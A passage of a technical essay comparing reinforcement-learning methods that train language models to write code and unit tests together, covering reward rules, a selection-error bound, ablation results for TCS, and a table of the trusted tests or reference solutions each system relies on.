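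The rule also gives no reward for some of the most useful tests. If all eight programs are B, t2 gets 0, just like t4. A reward of 0 makes some sense for training here, because a coder that never passes a test can't learn from it under GRPO. But the tester then has no incentive to keep writing the test until the coder can pass it.

In Absolute Zero, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Tasks include predicting the output and finding an input that produces it. The program defines the task, with no problem statement in words, so the expected output is correct by definition and the reward only has to control difficulty. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained this way gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. These gains don't show that a solve-rate reward would work when the tester has to predict what an English description requires.

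A formal verifier can provide similar certainty for programs written to a precise specification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model proposes specifications, then writes code and any proof steps the verifier needs. If the verifier accepts the code, the code meets the specification. A rejection is ambiguous because the code may be wrong, the proof incomplete or the specification impossible to meet. The verifier also can't check whether the specification matches what a person wanted.

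### Correctness first, attack second

TCS rewards tests in two stages, but both use a reference solution to determine which tests are correct, so it does not avoid the problem. The first stage rewards all correct tests, and the second rewards only those that also expose a wrong program. If A is the reference and B is the wrong program, the first stage rewards t1 and t2, and the second rewards only t2.

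Replacing the reference with a majority of the coder's programs would bring back the problem with agreement. If most of the programs were B, the first stage would reward tests that expect 0 for a list of negative numbers, and the second stage would train the tester to attack A. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* leaves checking tests by consistency to future work.

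Its theory shows what each stage should improve. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tests that the reference fails. For each wrong program, take the share of tests that it fails and the reference passes, and let $\delta$ be the lowest of these shares. If the tests are independent, their inputs obey the constraints, and at least one of $N$ programs is correct, choosing the program that passes the most of $K$ tests gives a wrong one with probability at most

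$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

provided that $\delta > \alpha$. The first stage should lower $\alpha$, and the second should raise $\delta$.

The bound is very loose. With 16 programs, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.48$, it takes 146 tests to bring the bound below 5%. With 16 tests, the number TCS uses in its main experiments on TACO, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. It is loose partly because $\alpha$ includes tests like t4, which every program fails and which therefore don't change the ranking. CURE's $\mu$ leaves those tests out.

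An experiment with the 7B model shows the effect of the second stage. The table gives its accuracy on TACO when trained with only the first reward or with both:

| Method | First reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 24.23% | 24.09% |
| Best of 16, using one trusted test | 35.83% | 36.26% |
| Best of 16, adding generated tests | 36.70% | 39.40% |

Generated tests added 0.9 points after training on the first reward alone and 3.1 points after training on both. The second stage made the model's tests more useful but didn't make the model better at writing programs in one attempt.

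Choosing programs with the model's own tests helped more when the model had been trained to write tests than when it had been trained to write programs. For the 1.5B model, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points after training only on writing programs, 7.5 points after training only on writing tests, and 8.2 points after training on both.

### What each system is given

CURE and ACE both depend on trusted tests, though descriptions of them can obscure this. Wang and colleagues present CURE as training without ground-truth code, and Huang and colleagues describe ACE as improving without external human supervision.

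| System | Trusted material or outside check | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT and ConVerTest | None | They rely on agreement, without training a model |
| Sol-Ver | None | It trains on programs and tests that agree |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Running the proposed program gives the right output |
| CURE | Trusted tests | They score the coder and identify correct programs |
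| ACE | Trusted tests | They help select programs for training |
| UTRL | Reference solutions | They filter out wrong tests |
| Code-A1 | Reference solutions | They check tests and correct expected outputs |
| ATGEN | Reference solutions and trusted tests | References check the tests, and trusted tests identify wrong programs |
| TCS | Reference solutions and trusted tests | References check the tests, and trusted tests score the coder |

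TCS needs the most, including at least 50 trusted tests for every training problem.

Trusted tests can't always replace a reference solution. If four programs fail a new test but trusted tests show that one of the programs is correct, the new test is wrong. But if all four also fail the trusted tests, the new test could be either t2 or t4, because wrong programs fail both. This is why CURE's formula can reward t4 when no program in the group is correct. Running a reference solution on the new input settles the question, so having one is most valuable on hard problems, where the coder may not have written any correct programs.

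When a problem has neither, a person could supply a few answers. TiCoder (Liang et al.) asks users for feedback on tests to clarify what a program should do. A training system could ask only about inputs on which its programs disagree. In the largest-number example, it would need to ask what the program should return for [-5, -2]. The answer, -2, confirms t2 and shows that B is wrong.
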